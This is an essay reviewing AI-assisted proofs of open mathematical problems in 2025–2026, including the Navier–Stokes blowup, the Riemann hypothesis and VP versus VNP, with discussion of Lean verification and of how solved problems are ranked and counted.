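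The team also warns of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without identifying the source. Something like this had already happened to the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, as the OpenAI collection recounts. They asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several false arguments, it produced an elegant and correct proof. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro the question afresh, it named Alon's paper.

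Success rates soon rose. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%), at a few hundred dollars per problem. This rate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the team used only problems that people had already written in formal logic. Progress on the hard problems was slower. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the 652 problems still open in August for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%).

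### First Proof

One way to avoid the trouble with old papers is to use problems whose solutions nobody has published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, set ten questions that had come up in their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already proved the answers, in about five pages or less, and had never put the proofs online or presented them in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form, gave everyone about a week to try the questions with any AI system, and released the solutions on 13 February.

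The questions are real research, but most are small pieces of it. Many are lemmas, intermediate steps toward a larger theorem, and would not merit a paper of their own. One is, roughly, whether every network contains a sizeable set of points with only weak connections to each other. The group also points out that proving a well-formed statement is the last stage of research. Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented equations for how they change.

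In the group's own trials, with one attempt per question, the best public models struggled with many of the ten. OpenAI then ran an unreleased model on all ten questions. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI said that at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct and withdrew another that it had been confident about. The Stack reported that OpenAI's researchers had sometimes prompted the model along the way and had kept no clear transcripts. By Quanta Magazine's count, models from all the entrants together solved more than half the questions, with varying amounts of human help. The organisers did not grade any of the solutions, and Nature noted that nobody could independently rule out human help.

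So "over half" is a loose figure, though a second round made it more believable. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), published in June, the organisers accepted only four systems and had expert referees grade their answers to ten new problems. ProofCouncil, one of three academic systems that work by calling public models many times, solved six of the ten for about $350 each. GPT-5.5 Pro, queried once per problem at about $12 a query, solved four of the nine problems on which *ProofCouncil* (2026) compares the two. By the summer, then, a public model could cheaply prove a fair share of the lemmas that working mathematicians need.

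### What mathematicians expected

Those who followed this most closely expected steady progress on modest problems. In October 2025 Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, thought that AI would help most with tedious tasks such as searching the literature. By April 2026 his view had changed somewhat. He told Quanta Magazine that the models were "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", with "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The proofs of that autumn made the description of low-hanging fruit out of date. But Tao also predicted that mathematicians would soon work on thousands of problems at once and study the results statistically, and the October release came close to that.

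In the same article, Ryu, who has since joined OpenAI, forecast "really, really impressive, substantial discoveries assisted by AI" within a year, or two or three model releases. This was too cautious, as the first came within weeks. In February, the First Proof group had chosen lemmas partly because it thought the main theorems of the larger works were beyond AI systems at the time. That assumption was reasonable then but became unsafe within months.

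Other expectations from that spring are harder to score. The *Scientific American* article *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded from First Proof that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians", and nobody Quanta Magazine interviewed in April thought that it would, but solved problems alone can't settle whether it will. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto went furthest in the other direction, writing after First Proof that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, worried less about what the models could prove than about mathematicians losing direct experience of understanding.

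In November 2025, Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, wrote in his part of the OpenAI collection that GPT-5 had sometimes saved him an hour or more. But he thought a language model was still unlikely to come up with the key idea for solving a difficult problem, by which he meant one that the standard tricks of its field can't solve. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture using tools from a distant field. Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the most prestigious journal in the subject, he would have recommended accepting it "without any hesitation".

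## May to November 2026: famous open problems are solved

The unit distance conjecture, which Gowers was judging, goes back to 1946, when Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. A finer grid can give more. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, each point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance exactly 1, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². That makes about 6n pairs. A spacing of 1/√65 gives about 8n. Refining the grid as n grows can beat any fixed multiple of n, though only slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any δ above zero, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^(1+δ) such pairs.

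OpenAI's model found arrangements that break this limit for some fixed δ and infinitely many values of n. The original proof gave no explicit δ, according to a statement from OpenAI that a reader quotes in tedsanders' discussion thread, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. RoboRhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026) reports that the model worked autonomously and that Will Sawin of Princeton then refined the result. The model's identity is less clear. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, while Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, credited GPT-5.5 Pro. Mathematicians could read this proof in the ordinary way. They still don't know the true growth rate, which lies between the rate the new arrangements achieve and an upper limit of about n^(4/3) from the 1980s.

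### July: the Jacobian conjecture

In July a counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had posed in 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return equally many, computing each output from the inputs by addition and multiplication. For example, the map F(x, y) = (x + y², y) is easy to undo, because the output (u, v) can only come from the input (u − v², v).

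The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area (or volume, with more variables) near each point. For a map of two variables that returns P and Q, it is

det J = (∂P/∂x)(∂Q/∂y) − (∂P/∂y)(∂Q/∂x).

In the example, the determinant is 1 · 1 − 2y · 0 = 1, so F bends the plane without changing any area. If the determinant is zero at a point, the map flattens the space around that point. Otherwise, calculus guarantees that one can undo the map nearby, but not everywhere at once.

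If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its determinant is a nonzero constant. This is because the determinants of the map and its inverse multiply to 1, and two polynomials can multiply to 1 only if both are constants. Keller's conjecture is the converse, that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its determinant is a nonzero constant. The inputs are complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1.

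A counterexample to this is one list of formulas and is easy to check. By a known theorem, any polynomial map from complex space to itself that never sends two different points to the same place has a polynomial inverse. Every counterexample must therefore send two different points to the same place, and whoever presents one can name those points. The checker multiplies out the determinant to confirm that every term containing a variable cancels, leaving a nonzero number, then puts the two points into the formulas to confirm that the outputs agree.

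Arithmetic modulo 3, in which only remainders after division by 3 count, gives a miniature version. With one variable the determinant is the derivative, and for f(x) = x − x³ that is 1 − 3x², which equals 1 because 3 counts as 0. But f(0) and f(1) are both 0, so the output doesn't determine the input. This example fails with complex numbers, where 3 is not 0, and no other one-variable function would work there, because a function with a constant derivative is a straight line. The cancellation has to come from several variables acting together. An example in some number of variables also gives one in every larger number, since the map can leave the extra variables unchanged.

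Of the year's famous results, this kind is the easiest to trust, because a computer algebra program can do both steps and nobody has to follow the reasoning that led to the formulas. As with any counterexample, search alone might have found it. But mathematicians had been trying to settle the conjecture for 87 years, and had published several proofs of it that turned out to contain mistakes, so the counterexample was not easy to find.

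### 1 August: ten results at once

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen (2026) admitted that he hadn't known about the Jacobian conjecture before it was resolved. OpenAI's next batch of solutions extended to his own field, the theory of quantum computing. On 1 August, the company announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model at the time, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI had picked problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years.

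One of them was a problem Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. It concerns games in which two players who can't talk to each other answer a referee's questions, and the rules limit their chance of winning to, say, one half. If they play many copies at the same time, they can coordinate their answers across copies, so their chance of winning all of them can be higher than a half multiplied by itself that many times. In one well-known game, winning two copies is no harder than winning one. In the 1990s Ran Raz proved that for ordinary players the chance still shrinks exponentially with enough copies. The open question was whether this holds for every game when the players share entangled quantum particles, and the model proved that it does.

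Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* lists other solved problems. One concerns lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Finding the lattice point nearest to a given target is computationally hard, and the model proved that approximating it is also hard, even when the allowed error factor grows as a power of the dimension. Another is the construction of a group, which is a system of symmetries, that shuffles of finitely many objects can't approximate. Yuen wrote that he felt the importance of these problems "in my bones".

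OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten results. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files do not contain "sorry", the word that tells Lean to accept a step without proof. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 in tokens per problem. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

### September: Navier–Stokes

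The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. In the usual notation they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any external force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small portion of fluid as the flow carries it along, and the second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Engineers use these equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which they call a blowup. Viscosity works against a blowup by evening out differences in speed, while the term (u · ∇)u can concentrate motion into ever smaller regions.

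In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a prize of a million dollars for each. The official text lists four statements, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. According to statements A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. According to statements C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth force together lead to a breakdown. Since only C and D allow a force, A and C could both be true.

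On 8 September OpenAI published a proof of C and D. In its solution the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex forms that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. The speed at the centre grows without limit while the total energy stays finite. The hard part was making the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms grow enormous yet cancel so exactly that the remaining force is smooth. Otherwise the proof would amount to pushing the fluid infinitely hard.

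OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set groups of AI agents, copies of an internal model that could run code and message each other, to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, they gave some groups the statements that smooth flows last and others the statements that they break down. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and periodically passed each group's best ideas to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to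 write it in Lean and get it through the checker.

So people chose the problem, decided where to put the agents and spread ideas among them, while the agents did the mathematics. People had also found this approach. Scientific American explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had noticed that the outside force, which most experts left out of the equations as unimportant, might be enough to make them break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge began using their method with Anthropic's models about a year before, and by 15 August they had a blowup for the Euler equations with a force. Their work was behind the rumour. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, called it exciting on the night before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge had that result first, and added that neither its researchers nor its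 agents had seen any of the work before its release.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observed that the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested. That was fair in September, because it was still possible that smooth flows last forever when no external force acts on them. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, released a proof of blowup without any force, which also has a Lean version. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy as one that experts had expected to work. The strategy is to compute a flow that nearly satisfies the equations and repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. On the same day, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu published a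 proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force.

### 6 October: 372 problems

The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result in the October release took between one and 20 million, so the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,000 times as many. For the October release, OpenAI again used an internal model but mostly ran it with little compute, and it finally published the number of attempts.

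| October release | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 4,000 |
| Problems with results | 372 (9%) |
| Solved in full, by OpenAI's account | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Solved in special cases | another 27%, or about 100 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof on 10 October | 42%, or about 156 |
| Papers published | 722 |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 |
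| Average computing per result | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |

About 6% of the problems tried therefore ended in a full solution. Some of these figures have since changed. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add Lean proofs as it obtained them, and 290 of the theorems had some Lean code by 12 November, though not always for the main result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a guide to the reactions, cites a late-November Quanta Magazine article that gives the number of results as 377. The number of withdrawals was still three in mid-November.

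OpenAI withdrew those three papers less than a day after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had ruined them, and none had a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues regard the 14 repairs as normal for research at this level, which seems right. But few people can have worked through 722 specialist papers in five weeks, which partly explains the low count of errors. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

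That collection lists more than a hundred groups of results, though it covers only computer science, combinatorics and neighbouring fields. One is the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns when it is hard even to approximate the best solution to a problem. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it for years. Another result is that colouring the plane so that no two points one unit apart match takes at least six colours. Seven are known to be enough, so the minimum is six or seven. A third is a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps, which many experts had thought was the minimum. Three years earlier, language models could not carry out the school method, which takes about n² steps.

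In 1900, David Hilbert asked whether some procedure can decide for every polynomial equation if it has a solution. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for solutions in whole numbers, and a new 62-page paper extends the answer to fractions. The paper relies on two others in the release, so a mistake in either would invalidate its proof too.

OpenAI reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If so, people did much less here than they had for Navier–Stokes. Outsiders can verify little of this, because the company published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. The most striking result in number theory, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure.

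### Four questions about a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has spent years persuading mathematicians to use Lean. On 12 November, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he listed questions a reader should ask before believing a theorem because of AI-written Lean code. Does the formal statement match the original? Does all the code compile without errors? Does it prove the intended statement, or has someone altered a definition along the way? Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

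Computers can answer the last three questions. Compiling mostly requires a large enough machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. For the third question, a program named Comparator checks a short file containing only the statement against the theorem that the long proof establishes. The fourth is a real concern, since Lean's developers had to fix a bug of this kind in the summer. The remedy is to run the same proof through several checkers written independently by different people.

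A person has to answer the first question. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, though nobody could ever prove it. An expert will spot the mistake in seconds. With other theorems, the difficulty is the length of the statement. Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users have built and checked by hand, doesn't yet contain everything that research needs. A recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

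More than a month after the October release, Buzzard wrote that people still hadn't run these tests on many of the results, though he saw no reason to expect failures. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, is about a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the accompanying Lean file proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that every Lean file covered its paper's main theorem, but anyone who assumes so will overestimate how many of the main results have been formally verified.

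Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They argue that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation from written mathematics into Lean, and they report that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result does not follow the written one. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to trust the paper because the Lean file passed, but much less of a problem for the theorem. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof establishes it even if the written argument is wrong. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the blowup with a force among theorems that people have formalised, next to his own theorem, the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres.

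A proof can also be evidence that its statement is right. Buzzard makes this point about the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in October. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that no person is known to have checked carefully. But the theorem is that a certain list is complete. If one of the definitions were wrong, the list would almost certainly miss a group, so the theorem would be false and no proof could pass. This catches only mistakes that make a theorem false, not ones that make it easier to prove, which is why short statements are so valuable.

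### 20 November: the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts as the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯. Euler found that it equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. Multiplying out the product gives the term 1/nˢ exactly once for each positive whole number n, because each n has exactly one factorisation into primes. The sum converges only when the real part of s is above 1, but there is a unique natural way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1.

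A zero is a value of s at which ζ(s) = 0. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find, and mathematicians call them trivial. All the others have a real part between 0 and 1, and the one nearest the real axis is at about ½ + 14.13i. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly ½.

The connection with primes is a formula. Let ψ(x) count the primes up to x and their powers, giving each power of a prime p the weight log p. Then

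ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ/ρ − (small terms),

where the sum runs over the nontrivial zeros ρ. The leading term x is the smooth estimate, and each zero adds a wave to it. If a zero has real part β, its wave grows like x^β, so the zeros furthest to the right do the most to throw the estimate off. They also come in mirror pairs, β and 1 − β, which means that ½ for all of them is the best one could hope for.

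There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the estimate for primes below x is off by at most √x · log x/(8π), which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion. It implies the same bound when x is far too large for anyone to count the primes.

In August Claude was asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis and instead produced a new result about the zeros. Anthropic called it an unintended byproduct, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The October release contained a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The result makes roughly the first ten digits of the estimated number of primes up to 10^100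 reliable, compared with about 46 digits under the full hypothesis.

Six weeks later Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes both. In the note Alpöge sketches the mathematics only in fragments. He traces the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov used for an analogous problem about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions, N, by building a polynomial that vanishes m times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N is at most D/m. With the ordinary whole numbers, it isn't clear what "m times over" should mean. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. He adds that he has not mastered large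 parts of the argument, and that he chose not to publish a written version that ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The archive contains the proof in 175,187 files, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The proof ends with the Riemann hypothesis and four theorems that extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, as they use the zeta function to study all the primes. Mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a much wider family of functions, which the proof does not cover.

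The worry about formal statements nearly disappears here. Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. The definition is one line: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. Since n can be 0, the second condition removes exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third excludes the one point where the zeta function has no proper value. That leaves Mathlib's definition of the zeta function to check, which is older than the proof and used in other work. The statement of October's 7/8 result is nine lines long and nearly as easy to read.

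The other three questions took about a day to answer. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks as they finished. Every file compiled, and the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the entire proof, 62 gigabytes when unpacked, in 28 minutes, and another did so in just over three minutes. The second comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false argument, assuming standard set theory is sound. Dozens of people compiled the code for themselves. On 21 November the volunteers who maintain Lean's library answered all four of Buzzard's questions favourably and declared their "full confidence" in the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

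An attempt to prove the same hypothesis without AI shows how different this is from the usual process. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, which Torres says a specialist had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

The Riemann proof involved much more human direction than most of the October results. Torres cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasts OpenAI's single prompts with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance of Claude, though the note gives a shorter timeline, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge, a professional number theorist, kept choosing what to try next, while Claude came up with the main idea and wrote a proof that Alpöge can't yet explain.

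### 23 November: the permanent and the determinant

Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with versions in Lean, as Aaronson reported at the time. Leslie Valiant introduced the problem in the late 1970s as an algebraic version of P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Valiant's version reduces to a question about two very similar formulas.

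For a square table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up every product that takes one entry from each row and each column, but half the products in the determinant carry a minus sign. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs make it possible to simplify the table row by row without changing the determinant, which gives the answer in a few thousand multiplications. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. The best general method known takes around 20 million steps for a 20 × 20 table, and the number of steps roughly doubles with each added row.

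The new theorem rules out any such shortcut by showing that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute an n × n permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. Such results are difficult to prove because the proof has to cover every possible method. Before the autumn, mathematicians could show only that rewriting an n × n permanent as the determinant of a larger table requires a number of rows that grows at least as fast as n². The October release raised that bound to n³, and the November theorem implies that no fixed power of n is enough.

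## How the post ranks problems and counts solutions

Binder ranks open problems by importance and counts how many of the top 300 have been solved. He does this to avoid selection bias, since anyone who argues from famous cases like the Riemann hypothesis may have picked them because AI solved them. He measures importance by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention a problem. To count the mentions, he searched zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature, with help from Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models.

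He wants the ranking to separate problems that have motivated whole subfields, such as the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, from the ten Erdős problems of October 2025. Those ten were so obscure that few people knew somebody had already solved them. As late as August 2026, Quanta Magazine wrote that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's problems. A count of Erdős's problems would have mixed central questions with ones that hardly anybody had tried.

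Binder repeats the ranking for every year since 1975. Problems move up and down as interest grows or fades, and he marks the ones that somebody solves. He can compare 2026 with earlier years on similar terms because each year's ranking covers the open problems that mathematicians were writing about most at the time.

### What a count of mentions measures

The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't require asking anyone for an opinion. It uses abstracts that thousands of mathematicians wrote over half a century, nearly all of them without AI in mind.

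The results depend on the search phrases, though. Many engineering papers on pipes and aircraft mention the Navier–Stokes equations without addressing whether a flow can blow up. "Riemann hypothesis" also turns up in papers on the analogous statement for curves over finite number systems, which André Weil proved in the 1940s. Somebody has to decide which of these mentions count. Problems without a settled name are very hard to find with any such search. One example is Nesterov's question about his downhill method, which Ernest Ryu answered with ChatGPT.

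Mentions also measure how much people work on a problem, which isn't quite the same as its importance. The graceful tree conjecture, about numbering the points of a branching diagram, has led to many papers that each deal with one more family of trees. A deeper problem that nobody knows how to start on may lead to far fewer. So the exact order of Binder's list isn't very reliable, but a central, well-known conjecture is very unlikely to be missing from the top 300.

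### Ninety-five solutions in six months

Binder gives the results by rank:

| Ranks | Problems | Solved since May 2026 | Yearly share since May 2026 | Solved 1975–2025 | Yearly share 1975–2025 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 5 | 95% | 5 | 1.0% | 96 |
| 11–30 | 20 | 4 | 38% | 10 | 1.0% | 39 |
| 31–100 | 70 | 23 | 62% | 39 | 1.1% | 57 |
| 101–300 | 200 | 63 | 60% | 123 | 1.3% | 47 |

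Each yearly share for 2026 is the share of problems solved divided by the length of the period in years. For example, 23 of the 70 problems ranked 31 to 100, or 33%, were solved in slightly more than half a year, which is a pace of 62% a year. The 95% for the top ten means that half of them were solved in about half a year.

The solutions since May 2026 total 95. AI systems, or people working with them, solved 88 of these problems, and people alone solved the other seven, according to a passage of the post quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026). That article also includes a Reddit chart in which 95 is the number of proofs people have supposedly produced since 2000. This is a different figure from Binder's, and the chart must cover only selected problems, since mathematicians publish thousands of papers a year.

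Binder's chart shows the top 100 problems in each year since 1975, with a dot for every solution. The dots are black for people, red for AI and purple for the two together. For 1975 to 2025, the table gives 54 solutions in the top 100, about one a year. The most in any year was four, in 1984 and 2008. Since May 2026 there have been 32, more than from 1992 to 2025. An interactive version names all 300 problems.

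The choice of colour between AI alone and a team is partly a matter of judgement. A person chose every problem that OpenAI's model solved from a single prompt, and Alpöge guided Claude for weeks or months towards the Riemann proof. The figure of 88 avoids this problem because it combines both classes. It still depends on separating people who used AI from people who didn't, and a mathematician who asked a model for one lemma and didn't mention it would be wrongly counted as working without AI.

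The solved share hardly depends on rank. AI and people solved nine of the top 30 (30%), 23 of the next 70 (33%) and 63 of the last 200 (32%). Before AI, the yearly rate was also close to 1% at every level. Binder suggests that the five solutions in the top ten may be luck, or the result of extra effort on the most famous problems. Luck is enough to explain them, because if each problem had the same 32% chance of being solved, five or more of the top ten would be solved almost one time in five.

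This is also the best defence of the ranking. If problem 40 should be problem 240, the total doesn't change, and even a moderately different set of 300 would probably give a similar share. But it also suggests that rank is a poor guide to difficulty, so Binder can't use the ranking to show that AI solved the hard problems as readily as the easy ones.

Binder does compare the kinds of solution. In August some people, including Gowers on his blog, speculated that language models were especially good at finding counterexamples. In Binder's count, explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI solutions and a quarter of those people found over the last decade. Disproofs of any kind, including those that show an exception must exist without producing one, make up a third of both groups. At the old rate people would have solved only about 35 listed problems in a decade, so the difference in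 the share of counterexamples means very little.

### Proofs that nobody has checked yet

Binder counts alleged proofs as well as established ones. He writes that the past six months would remain incredible "even if several of the alleged proofs turn out to be flawed". He is right about the top 100, where 28 of the 32 solutions would have to fail for the count to drop to the old record for a full year. OpenAI has withdrawn very few of its October papers, and the best-known results have Lean proofs.

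The comparison with earlier years is still a little unfair. Mathematicians have had decades to find mistakes in proofs announced in 1985, and the table leaves out any that were wrong, but it may well include a wrong proof announced in October 2026.

The seven problems that people solved alone give a rough idea of how much this could matter. From 1975 to 2025, people solved 177 of the top 300 problems, or about 3.5 a year. At that pace, they would have solved about two since May. If solutions arrive at random, the chance of seven or more in that time is about three in a thousand. Perhaps some of the seven proofs are wrong, some of their authors used AI without saying so, or mathematicians have become more productive since the 1970s.

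Suppose the whole excess comes from counting recent claims too generously, and that AI's claims are counted just as generously. Then both figures are almost four times too high, and the 88 shrinks to about 23, which is still around 12 times the old pace. The calculation is crude because seven is a small number, but it suggests that the speed-up would look modest only under more pessimistic assumptions.

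### Asking language models what matters

ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics done by AI agents, ranks problems by asking language models which ones are important. Leech and colleagues used this ranking to show how much the October release mattered, and found that the apparent proofs covered 90 of the top 500 problems. The similarity to Binder's 95 is a coincidence. His count covers six months of work by everybody, on a list of 300 problems from a different source.

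A model compares two problems at a time and judges which is more important. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) lists the considerations: how much a solution would matter, how central the problem is to its field, how far it reaches into other fields, how famous it is, and what practical or scientific use it might have. ProofAtlas then combines the judgments, giving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models a weight of 1.00 and the Chinese model families GLM and DeepSeek weights of 0.95 and 0.90 respectively. It describes these weights as modelling choices, not measurements of how often each family is right.

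The edition of 6 October ranks 1,273 problems and publishes the top 500. There are about 810,000 ways to pair 1,273 problems, so it helps to have a method that can rank them without comparing every pair. Statisticians often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each problem a score s and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A computer then looks for the scores that make the actual judgments most likely.

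Here is an invented example with three problems, in which each model family judges each pair once.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Weight | Prefer the second | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | OpenAI, Claude, GLM | 2.95 | DeepSeek | 0.90 |
| A and C | OpenAI, Claude, DeepSeek | 2.90 | GLM | 0.95 |
| B and C | OpenAI, Claude | 2.00 | GLM, DeepSeek | 1.85 |

DeepSeek's judgments form a cycle, with B ranked above A, A above C and C above B. This can easily happen when judges compare only two items at a time, and it is one reason to fit scores instead of reading the order directly from the judgments. If A's score is 100, the best fit gives B about 32 and C about 31. These scores imply that a judge would prefer A to B about 76% of the time, and B to C only 51% of the time. B is ahead of C only because two of the families were trusted slightly less and so given less weight. With equal weights,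 B and C would tie exactly.

To check how firm the order is, ProofAtlas repeats the fit 1,000 times on resampled judgments, a method called the bootstrap. In the example, one could draw three pairs at random from the three, allowing repeats and keeping all the judgments on a pair together. Three of the 27 possible draws consist of one pair drawn three times, which leaves a problem with no judgments, so the fit fails. A comes first in the remaining 24. B beats C in 18 of these. The other six don't include the pair B and C, and C comes out ahead because it did slightly better against A. So we can be confident that A is first but not that B is second, and ProofAtlas likewise warns that nearby ranks can be uncertain.

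The bootstrap can't detect a bias that all the judges share. The four model families were trained on much the same books, papers and websites, so they probably overrate the same famous problems, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts. ProofAtlas also organises AI agents to work on open problems, and it would be uncomfortable if AI systems chose the problems, solved them and rated their importance.

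This objection largely doesn't apply to Binder's method, because the ranking is based on what mathematicians wrote. Fable's help matters mainly if it suggested which problems to search for, since a model asked to name important open problems in late 2026 might name the ones that had just been in the news.

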